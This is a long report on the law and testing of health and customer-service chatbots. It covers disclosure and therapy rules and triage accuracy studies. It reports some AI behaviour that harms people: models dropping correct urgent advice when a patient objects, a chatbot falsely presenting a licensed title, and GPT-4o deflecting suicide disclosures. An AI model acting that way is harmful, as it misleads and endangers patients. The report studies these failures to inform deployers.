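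Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that customers should do the checking. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. In Hamm, the clinic argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many consumers put particular trust in computer-generated answers, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. The Munich court likewise rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

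Consumer law determines whether a written exclusion would be more effective. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, Low (2024) wondered whether the airline's terms would be enforceable against a consumer even if it had produced them. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The revised EU directive prevents manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to an injured person. A disclaimer also does not make an unlicensed therapy service legal.

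General warnings are also weak in practice because they appear beside right and wrong answers alike. The woman on warfarin in the earlier example would have seen the same warning under the correct dose and the dangerous reply. A specific statement, such as "I can't approve late returns, so a colleague will decide", is more useful to the customer and probably to the deployer's lawyers. Disclaimers may reduce liability slightly, but a deployer would be unwise to treat them as its main protection.

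### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own may therefore be both provider and deployer.

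The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this narrowly. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that an average person in the expected audience should have "almost no doubt left" that AI is being used. AI-powered companion pets, including those bought by care homes, do not qualify for the exception. A single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but riskier systems, especially those used by vulnerable people, are likely to need periodic reminders. An agent that contacts people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

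Deployers have a separate duty to inform people who are exposed to a system that recognises emotions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This covers a phone system that estimates a caller's anger from her tone and a robot that reads a resident's expression, but not a chatbot that only detects angry words in typed text.

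The duties in Article 50 bind companies whatever the status of the European Commission's guidelines, which only interpret those duties. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

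The European Union's Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law amending the AI Act, did not change the rule on chatbot disclosure. Within Article 50, it rewrote only the paragraph on codes of practice. It also gave companies extra time to start marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this delay does not extend to systems that talk with people. Systems already on the market before August have had to comply with the marking rule since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

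The Omnibus softened one duty on deployers. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, considering the people on whom the system is used, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

California has a more specific rule for health care, AB 3030, in force since January 2025. It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must stay on display throughout an online chat and play at both the start and the end of an audio message. The rule does not cover messages about appointments or billing, or messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The review exemption suits letters and emails better than live chat, where nobody has time to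 review each reply.

Patients may know that they are talking to a machine without knowing who is allowed to use what they disclose. Liu writes in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that people may take a chatbot's empathy as a sign of legal confidentiality. The main American health privacy law generally covers only organisations such as health providers and insurers, and their business associates, so it does not cover many consumer chatbots. It would normally cover a hospital's own chatbot, but often not a therapy app that someone downloads.

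### Licensed titles and automated therapy

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's rules on professional titles to AI. Companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not use terms, letters or phrases in the system or its advertising that imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, which the professional licensing boards can pursue.

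A medical advice chatbot called "Dr. Anna" is an obvious risk under this law. Disclosing that it is an AI may not be enough if the name and wording still suggest that a licensed doctor is behind the advice. The Aesthetify case shows that a system can produce a false title that nobody chose, so deployers should test their chatbots with questions such as "Are you a nurse?" as well as check their own advertising.

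Illinois and Nevada regulate the service itself. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, only a licensed professional may offer or advertise therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as preparing records, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

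Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, bars AI providers from claiming that a system can deliver professional mental health care. It also bars them from offering a system programmed to provide services that would count as such care if a person provided them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Like Illinois, Nevada lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative support.

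These laws are hard to apply to borderline products. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so the exemption probably covers an app that teaches breathing exercises but not one that discusses a user's childhood every week. A company whose app falls between these has to judge whether the app's conversations amount to therapy, whatever the company calls them.

Whether such bans protect people is disputed. Supporters can point out that a therapist who harms a client may lose their licence, a penalty that cannot apply to a chatbot. The case against the bans is that many people cannot get a therapist. Someone in Illinois who loses access to a specialised product may instead use a general chatbot with fewer safeguards, and the KFF poll suggests that many Americans already use AI tools for mental health advice. The bans would do the most good if people turned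 to human care instead, but it is unclear how often that happens.

### Crisis protocols

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Such a chatbot may engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

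Operators must give further protection to users they know are minors, including a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Customer-service bots are exempt, but only if they are used solely for customer service or one of a few other business purposes. A bot that tracks parcels clearly qualifies. The insurer's wellbeing assistant that the widower wrote to every evening is much less likely to qualify, because it offers company and remembers him. A talking companion robot could also meet the law's definition, though Paro does not because it cannot converse. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional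 responses, and empathic robots are designed to provoke such responses.

A bank whose bot is exempt from SB 243 will still hear from customers in crisis, including some who have just lost their savings. It would be reckless not to prepare for them, whichever method the bank uses to detect a crisis.

### When a health chatbot is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. In the United States, the test is whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An exemption for decision-support software covers some tools for health professionals but not tools for patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not enforce its device requirements for low-risk wellness products, such as apps for relaxation or sleep habits.

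On 6 November 2025 the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised by then. The committee considered a hypothetical language-model therapist, first prescribed by doctors for adults with depression and then for wider uses, including sale without a prescription. The committee's advice did not change the legal test, so a company that claims its chatbot treats depression still needs FDA authorisation before selling it.

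This gives companies a strong incentive to market their products as wellness products. The label may help exempt a product from FDA device regulation if the product's functions match it, but state law can still apply. A "wellness coach" that conducts weekly sessions on a user's trauma could fall outside device regulation and still be illegal in Illinois.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, considers a general language model unlikely to be a medical device if it comes with no medical claims, but likely to be one if a company develops or adapts it for a medical purpose. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, the MHRA looks at both the software's intended purpose and how it works. Much British medical software is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, although the MHRA has proposed moving more of it into higher classes.

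The EU classifies medical software more strictly. Under its medical device regulation, software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before sale. This will often include symptom checkers that advise patients whether to go to hospital. A device that needs outside assessment is generally also high-risk under the AI Act, which separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

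A hospital that buys a chatbot or empathic robot should ask the supplier whether it is regulated as a medical device and what its exact intended purpose is. If a chatbot is approved for giving information and the hospital uses it to decide who needs an ambulance, the hospital is using it outside its intended purpose and may take on the manufacturer's duties.

### The right to reach a human

Spain has gone furthest in giving customers this right. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect at the end of December 2025 and gives companies until the end of December 2026 to adapt. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. They may not rely solely on automated systems and must connect customers to a person on request. The target is to answer 95% of telephone requests within three minutes. The time limit is important because the offer of a person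 is of little use to a customer who then waits an hour on hold.

Two EU rules give people a limited right to human intervention. Since June 2026, customers buying financial services at a distance have been able to request it when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, both before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation also provides this right for certain decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automated loan refusal would normally qualify, but an automated refusal to refund a pair of headphones probably would not.

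American law has no general equivalent. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose AI use at the start of a customer service contact and to transfer customers to a human in the United States on request. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. California's AB 3030 requires only that patients be told how to contact a human, and sets no deadline for a reply.

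### The duties applied to three uses

The table assumes that each deployer serves people in all the places mentioned. The therapy chatbot talks to clients without a therapist taking part.

| Duty | Shop's refund bot | Hospital's symptom checker | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for false statements | Yes. The shop may have to pay what the bot wrongly promised. | Yes. The Hamm court expects special care in health matters. | Yes, with psychological harm included under the new EU directive. |
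| Disclosing that it is a machine | EU Article 50 | EU Article 50; California AB 3030 | EU Article 50; AB 3030 if a clinic runs it; SB 243 if users could mistake it for a human |
| Notice of emotion recognition | EU, if it reads voices or faces | EU, if it reads voices or faces | EU, if it reads voices or faces |
| Not implying a health licence | Rarely relevant | California AB 489 | California AB 489; Nevada also bans claims that it can provide professional care |
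| Limits on therapy | None | None, if it stays with triage | Illinois and Nevada prohibit it |
| Crisis protocol under SB 243 | Exempt if used only for customer service | Probably outside the law, if it does not sustain a relationship | Required if it meets the definition of a companion |
| Medical device rules | No | Likely; at least class IIa in the EU if it informs treatment decisions | Yes, if the maker intends it to treat a condition |
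| Access to a human | Spain, for large companies | California requires contact instructions | California requires contact instructions if a clinic runs it |

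## Testing whether the advice is right

A deployer that may be held responsible for its chatbot's advice needs to know how often that advice is wrong. The usual test uses written cases called vignettes. A doctor describes an imaginary patient in a paragraph or so, and several doctors agree on how urgently that patient needs help. The tester gives the description to the chatbot, sorts its reply into one of the same levels of urgency, and compares that level with the one the doctors chose.

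Written cases are safe and cheap, and they can include emergencies that a clinic rarely sees. The tester can also change one detail and keep the rest the same, to see whether it matters. But someone has to choose the cases, decide the right answers, word the question and interpret the reply. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between a good model and a bad one.

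### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions from the public. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for a total of 60 cases.

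The researchers ran every case in 16 variants by switching four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care such as poor insurance, and a misleading remark from someone else ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). That produced 960 replies, each from a new conversation. Three of the study's doctors used published guidelines to decide the correct urgency level for each case. Half the cases had one correct level, and the rest allowed either of two neighbouring levels.

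These are the results for the cases with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline result, in the last row, was that ChatGPT Health told a patient with an emergency to see a doctor within a day or two in 33 of 64 replies. Its errors in the least urgent cases were milder. It told many people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

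All 64 emergency replies concerned either an asthma attack that four doses of a rescue inhaler had not settled or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the sample replies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, the chatbot often noted the warning signs but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The chatbot recognised every ketoacidosis emergency from symptoms alone, but missed 5 of 16 when it was also given blood test results. Some of these results were normal, and the chatbot called them reassuring.

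The team also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with more complicated cases with an "element of time". The miss rate was 52% for the other two emergencies and 17% for all six combined. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

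In the cases with two acceptable answers, the misleading remarks raised the share of replies that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the changed replies stayed within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study had too few misses to rule one out. The data are consistent with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage.

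ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard, a banner that links to the American crisis line, appeared inconsistently. The team tested it with seven imaginary patients who had suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions of these cases and in 41 of 224 replies. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, adding results increased the banner's appearances from 7 of 16 replies to all 16.

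Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. This is less certain, because almost all of the difference comes from the patient whose antidepressants had failed. Even if that conclusion is wrong, the banner's unpredictability is a problem because a deployer can't plan around it.

OpenAI disputed the study's method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company added that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that few users had access to it at the time.

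The study's prompt did rule out such a conversation. It told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first, and to give a percentage for its confidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out, so a chatbot that fails with tidy information is unlikely to do better with less. That is plausible, but a chatbot can ask a real patient for the missing facts.

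One of the journal's reviewers raised much of this before publication. In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues, the reviewer doubts that patients write like the prompts, and worries about the forced letter answers and about basing such a large claim on four emergency cases. The reviewer also points out that 16 variants of a case add little if the variations barely change the answer, which would make the study effectively much smaller than its 960 replies suggest.

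### How the format changes the score

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney then tested how much of the result came from the format (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). They ran two experiments on ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia.

The first experiment used 17 scenarios written for the study with help from language models. The most striking result came from a single asthma case, which five models each answered 25 times in each of two formats. When the models could answer in their own words, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to pick a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times, and the two Claude models each chose it all 25 times.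 Across the 17 scenarios, the models scored 6.4 points higher on messages written the way a patient might write them than on the exam format.

An early version of the paper took this to mean that the models perform better in natural conversation, but the second experiment contradicted that. The team used the versions of the original 60 cases that had no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. A language model rewrote each case in a patient's words without adding or removing any facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models then answered the cases in four formats.

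| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text in a patient's words scored slightly worse than the original exam format, and much worse in the emergencies, where the result happened to be close to the original study's 52%. In every one of those emergency misses, the scorers classed the advice as seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, but the replies were more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, a typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check.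 When the models had to reduce their advice on the same message to a single letter, all 12 answers were "go now".

Two language models sorted the free-text replies into levels of urgency and disagreed on 11.5% of them. A doctor then reviewed a small sample that the team had weighted towards difficult replies. On 15 contested replies, the doctor always agreed with at least one of the two models about what the reply recommended. But the doctor's own view of the right urgency fell within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. Much of the dispute was therefore between doctors about how urgent the cases were. In particular, this doctor disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

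These results don't show that ChatGPT Health is unsafe. The 52% comes from four versions of two illnesses under instructions that no patient would give, and at least one doctor would call some of the misses good advice. But the reanalysis doesn't show that it is safe either. All six models under-triaged the asthma case without test results in most replies, whatever the format, and ChatGPT Health did so in 15 of 16. Someone who is told "within 24–48 hours" during a worsening asthma attack may well wait until morning. The reanalysis also doesn't change the finding about the suicide banner, which depends only on whether the banner appeared and not on anyone's interpretation.

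There is even less evidence that natural conversation solves the problem. The first experiment found a gain, but it used invented scenarios and changed the format in several ways at once. The gain disappeared when the original facts were held fixed. Neither experiment included a conversation. In about 60% of the free-text replies, the advice depended on information the model hadn't yet been given, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before anyone could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one with scripted answers to such questions.

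The model generates a new reply for each format, so their comparison cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice is scored.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of its 50 high-risk replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

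### Harm from what an answer leaves out

A triage test scores a single decision, but most medical advice contains several. A reply can be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous because it omits one of those decisions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that counts such omissions.

The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and altered details to protect patients. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. Language models proposed actions a doctor might take, both good and bad, and physicians narrowed these to 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm, and scores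 near the middle meant that the action was debatable. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians independently rated it as severe; otherwise it was downgraded to moderate.

The latest version of the paper covers 20 recent or well-known language models and four tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The four search tools had the lowest rates. Across all systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

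The researchers also scored the option of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model did better, but the comparison is useful only where the patient would otherwise get no advice.

NOHARM's main score gives more weight to dangerous errors, counting a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. Suppose a case calls for nine actions, eight minor and one vital. A reply that misses only the vital one includes 8 of the 9 actions, or 89%, but its weighted score is 8 out of 32 points, or 25%. The full score combines this measure of completeness with a similar measure of how many of the recommended actions were sound.

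Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader behind these rates was strict and often marked an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. The cases were also difficult questions that one doctor sends to another, so the percentages don't apply to a patient asking about a rash. The finding about omissions probably still applies to patients, because it doesn't depend on specialist vocabulary.

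A guardrail that compares a draft reply with approved text can catch a false statement, but it can't catch a missing warning sign because it checks only what the reply says. To catch omissions, a deployer needs a list of what an answer on each topic must contain, such as when to seek emergency care, and a check that each reply includes those items.

The same paper tested 101 doctors on the cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. The transcripts show that they fell short because they often left out appropriate actions the assistant had suggested. If they had adopted every suggestion, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. Patients may miss even more of the advice than trained doctors do.

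### What happens when the public uses the model

A randomised trial run from Oxford measured that loss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten scenarios each to imagine at home. Participants had to choose among five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

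When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

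The researchers used the transcripts to trace where information was lost, and found that some never reached the model. In 30 conversations that the team read closely, 16 people began with only part of the relevant information, and 7 of those added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, whereas they nearly always did so when given the full text.

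Information was also lost after the models replied. In about half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely able to tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

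The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores did not predict how well people did when using a model. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of licensing-exam questions correctly, while the people using it scored below 20%. Conversations with simulated patients also predicted people's results poorly.

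The trial ran in late 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones, so its results may no longer hold. OpenAI raised the same objection to an earlier chatbot study, telling OPB that the study used a version of ChatGPT whose problems the company has since partly corrected. Newer models may well be better at asking for missing facts, which would reduce the information lost when users describe their symptoms. But longer and more knowledgeable answers could increase the information lost when users read the advice, and only another trial with people can show whether newer models do better overall. Participants also had no symptoms and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to try hard than someone in pain.

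### Patients with real symptoms in Portugal

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied people in Portugal who were actually ill. These patients used a symptom checker made by Ada Health, a German company, and built into the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The checker asks about symptoms, lists likely conditions and recommends a level of care. Patients reported what they planned to do, once before the assessment and again after reading the result, and the researchers used health records and an email survey to find out what they did. Three senior CUF doctors judged which level of care each patient had needed, without seeing the patient's plans or Ada's advice.

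The share of appropriate plans rose from 30.0% before the assessment to 35.3% after it. Of the care that nearly the same group of patients eventually received, 64.4% was appropriate.

Most of the improvement therefore came after people had read the advice, when the app showed buttons for booking the recommended kind of care, such as a video call with a GP. Plans to see a specialist also changed after this point. Slightly more people planned to see one after reading the report than before, but far fewer went, and visits to primary care rose instead. Convenient booking is a likely reason. Cotte and colleagues did not record which buttons each person clicked, so they attribute the change to the advice and booking together.

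They argue that the advice mattered, since people who made an appropriate plan after the assessment, before any buttons appeared, had 2.84 times the odds of getting appropriate care. But this only compares people who planned well with people who planned badly. Ada's advice was right in 77.0% of the cases the doctors rated, and after statistical adjustment, correct advice did not significantly predict that the patient got the right care.

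The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the app from what would have happened anyway. Symptoms change within days, and people change their plans accordingly. The doctors also worked from the notes of each visit, so they presumably knew what kind of care the patient had received, which may have made that care look more appropriate.

The study covered a small and unusual part of the app's users. CUF invited 33,746 people and enrolled 1,470, and the researchers know what 721 of them did. Enrolment required sharing the report with a CUF doctor, which people do when they already intend to see one. Nearly all the authors work for Ada or CUF, although a CUF statistician audited the analysis independently of Ada.

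The results on emergency care are mixed. Of 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The doctors could judge 29 of these, and agreed that 27 had not needed emergency care. The other two, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, saw other doctors although Ada had told them to go to an emergency department. Emergency care made up 13.4% of what people planned and 21.2% of what they did, although Cotte and colleagues, whose table gives these figures, write in their discussion that emergency visits fell. Some of the rise was good, because more than half of the appropriate emergency visits were by people who had not planned one.

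### What to ask about an accuracy claim

A supplier usually gives a deployer one number, such as "95% accurate". How useful that number is depends on a few facts that the supplier should be able to provide.

Doctors outside the company should write the cases and set the right answers, and the supplier should report how often those doctors disagreed. The number of different cases matters more than the number of replies. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies in 128 replies, but the cases were variants of only four emergencies. At 95% confidence, four successes in four independent cases are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 53%. With 128 independent cases, that upper limit would be about 2.3%. Repeating a case is a useful test of whether the system is consistent, but it provides little evidence about illnesses that nobody included.

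An evaluation should report under-triage and over-triage separately for each level of urgency, because an overall score can hide a change that matters. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam instructions from the original cases, overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of the four emergencies roughly doubled. The deployer should also find out whether omissions counted as errors and how the scorers treated advice such as "go now if the inhaler stops working". The simplest way is to read twenty of the replies that the scorers marked wrong.

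The deployer should ask whether real users took part, because without them a claim about accuracy applies only to the model. If users did take part, the deployer should also ask whether they had symptoms, how many dropped out, and what the comparison group used. The Oxford trial had a proper comparison group, but none of its participants were ill. The Portuguese study included sick people but didn't compare them with another group. A supervised trial with the deployer's own patients can provide both.

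A deployer should test the finished system, with its own instructions and guardrails, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The ChatGPT Health results describe a product running on a small model, GPT-5-mini, over three days in January 2026. The instructions given to a model also matter. GPT-5.3 Instant scored between 74% and 87% in the four Macquarie formats, and reached 90% in a single run when the researchers told it to reason like a frontline clinician.

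Comparing advertised numbers with the original paper can also reveal errors. Ada Health's *Care utilization* page cites the Portuguese study for a "216% increase" in patients making appropriate decisions. The share rose from 29.8% to 64.4%, which is 2.16 times as high, so the increase was 116%. Ada Health (2026) correctly wrote "more than doubled" in its press release. The web page also gives a figure of 93% for patients who "appropriately avoided an unnecessary ED visit", which represents 27 of 29 people.

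## Testing whole conversations and releasing in stages

Written cases mostly test a single reply. A deployer has to test whole conversations to find out whether a system asks for missing facts and acts on the answers. The safest order is to start where nobody can get hurt, then bring in real patients or customers, and withdraw human supervision only as evidence builds up.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
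|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients or customers | How often the system fails on thousands of chosen cases, including emergencies | Whether real people talk and behave like the simulation |
| Staff playing patients | How it copes with live speech and expert probing | How people describe an illness they don't understand |
| Real patients, with a human watching | Whether patients can use it, and which problems are common | Rare failures, and how people behave when nobody is watching |
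| Real patients, with a human reviewing every decision | How often professionals disagree with it | Errors that the reviewers also miss |
| Real patients, with a human reviewing a sample | Whether its performance changes over time | Most individual failures outside the sample |

### Simulated patients and customers

Amazon's *PatientAgentBench* simulates both the patient and the clinic's software. It draws a condition, a severity, a task, an age and a personality at random, and a language model turns these into a patient with a medical record and a story about why they want help. Another model plays the patient. The agent under test can see the record but not the story, so it has to find out what is wrong by asking. It also has 15 tools for jobs such as finding a free appointment or requesting a refill. The agent's actions update the simulated clinic, so a slot that it books is no longer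 free.

A conversation can last up to 15 turns. Two grader models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then read the transcript, the record of tool use and the patient's full story. They apply 102 criteria in six areas and score each area from 1 to 5. An average of 3 or more is a pass. Amazon ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. These are the pass rates for five of them.

| Model | Completing the task | Using the tools properly | Clinical safety | Triage |
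|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 89% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 95% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 58% | 56% | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed almost every task patients asked for but failed at triage nearly two times in three. In an invented example of how this can happen, a woman whose record lists warfarin asks for an appointment because she has had a headache since the weekend. One agent finds a slot on Thursday, checks that the time suits her and books it, all without error. Another agent first asks whether she has hit her head, learns that she fell on Saturday, and tells her to go to an emergency department, because a blow to the head can cause bleeding in the brain and warfarin makes that more likely. A test that checked only the clinic's calendar would score the first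 agent higher because it booked the appointment.

Most triage failures came from asking too few questions, especially when a patient with several illnesses wanted something routine such as a refill. A failed score didn't usually mean a missed emergency, and even the weak models reliably escalated obvious ones. Amazon deliberately made two-thirds of the scenarios complicated, so the pass rates don't show how often these models would fail in an ordinary clinic.

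The patient's personality affected scores more than any other attribute the team analysed. Triage was worst with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little information. The weakest models sometimes withdrew correct advice to seek urgent care when the patient objected. A deployer that tests only with polite, talkative patients will miss these failures.

Amazon's team then added clinical screening rules to the agent's instructions, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% in every area with the same model. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to change. But the team used the same benchmark to guide the changes and to measure their effect, so some of the gain may not carry over to other patients. Deployers can guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a final test.

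To test the fraud-report system in *Helping Customers in Distress*, NatWest's researchers had a language model play customers, using transcripts of past phone calls and the details of each case. In about 3,000 of these simulated cases, the system had to decide whether the customer was reporting fraud, a scam or a disputed payment, or whether there wasn't enough information to tell. Depending on the model, it was 20% to 31% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16%. The simulated customers may have been too forthcoming, though the gap could have other causes because the two tests used different conversations. The bank published only relative gains, so readers can't tell how many customers the system would still send to the wrong team.

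A good overall score can also hide a dangerous pattern. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o conduct ten first interviews with simulated psychiatric patients and compared them with six by psychiatrists and psychologists. The model drew out 88% of the relevant background facts, compared with 39% for the clinicians. It also identified the patient's safety risk in nine of its ten interviews, while the clinicians did so in three of six.

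But in seven of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after the patient disclosed something relevant to that risk, usually passive suicidal thoughts. In six of the seven, it didn't acknowledge the disclosure. One patient said she got tired of everything sometimes but wasn't going to do anything, and GPT-4o's next question was about her concentration. A clinician who got a similar deflection in the same case stayed on the subject for six turns in a row.

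The rate comes from ten conversations with one 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The clinicians also had only 20 minutes, while such interviews routinely take more than an hour at Johns Hopkins, where the team works. The pattern is still worth testing for in any system that asks about suicide, because a deployer that counted only the facts collected would have ranked GPT-4o above the clinicians.

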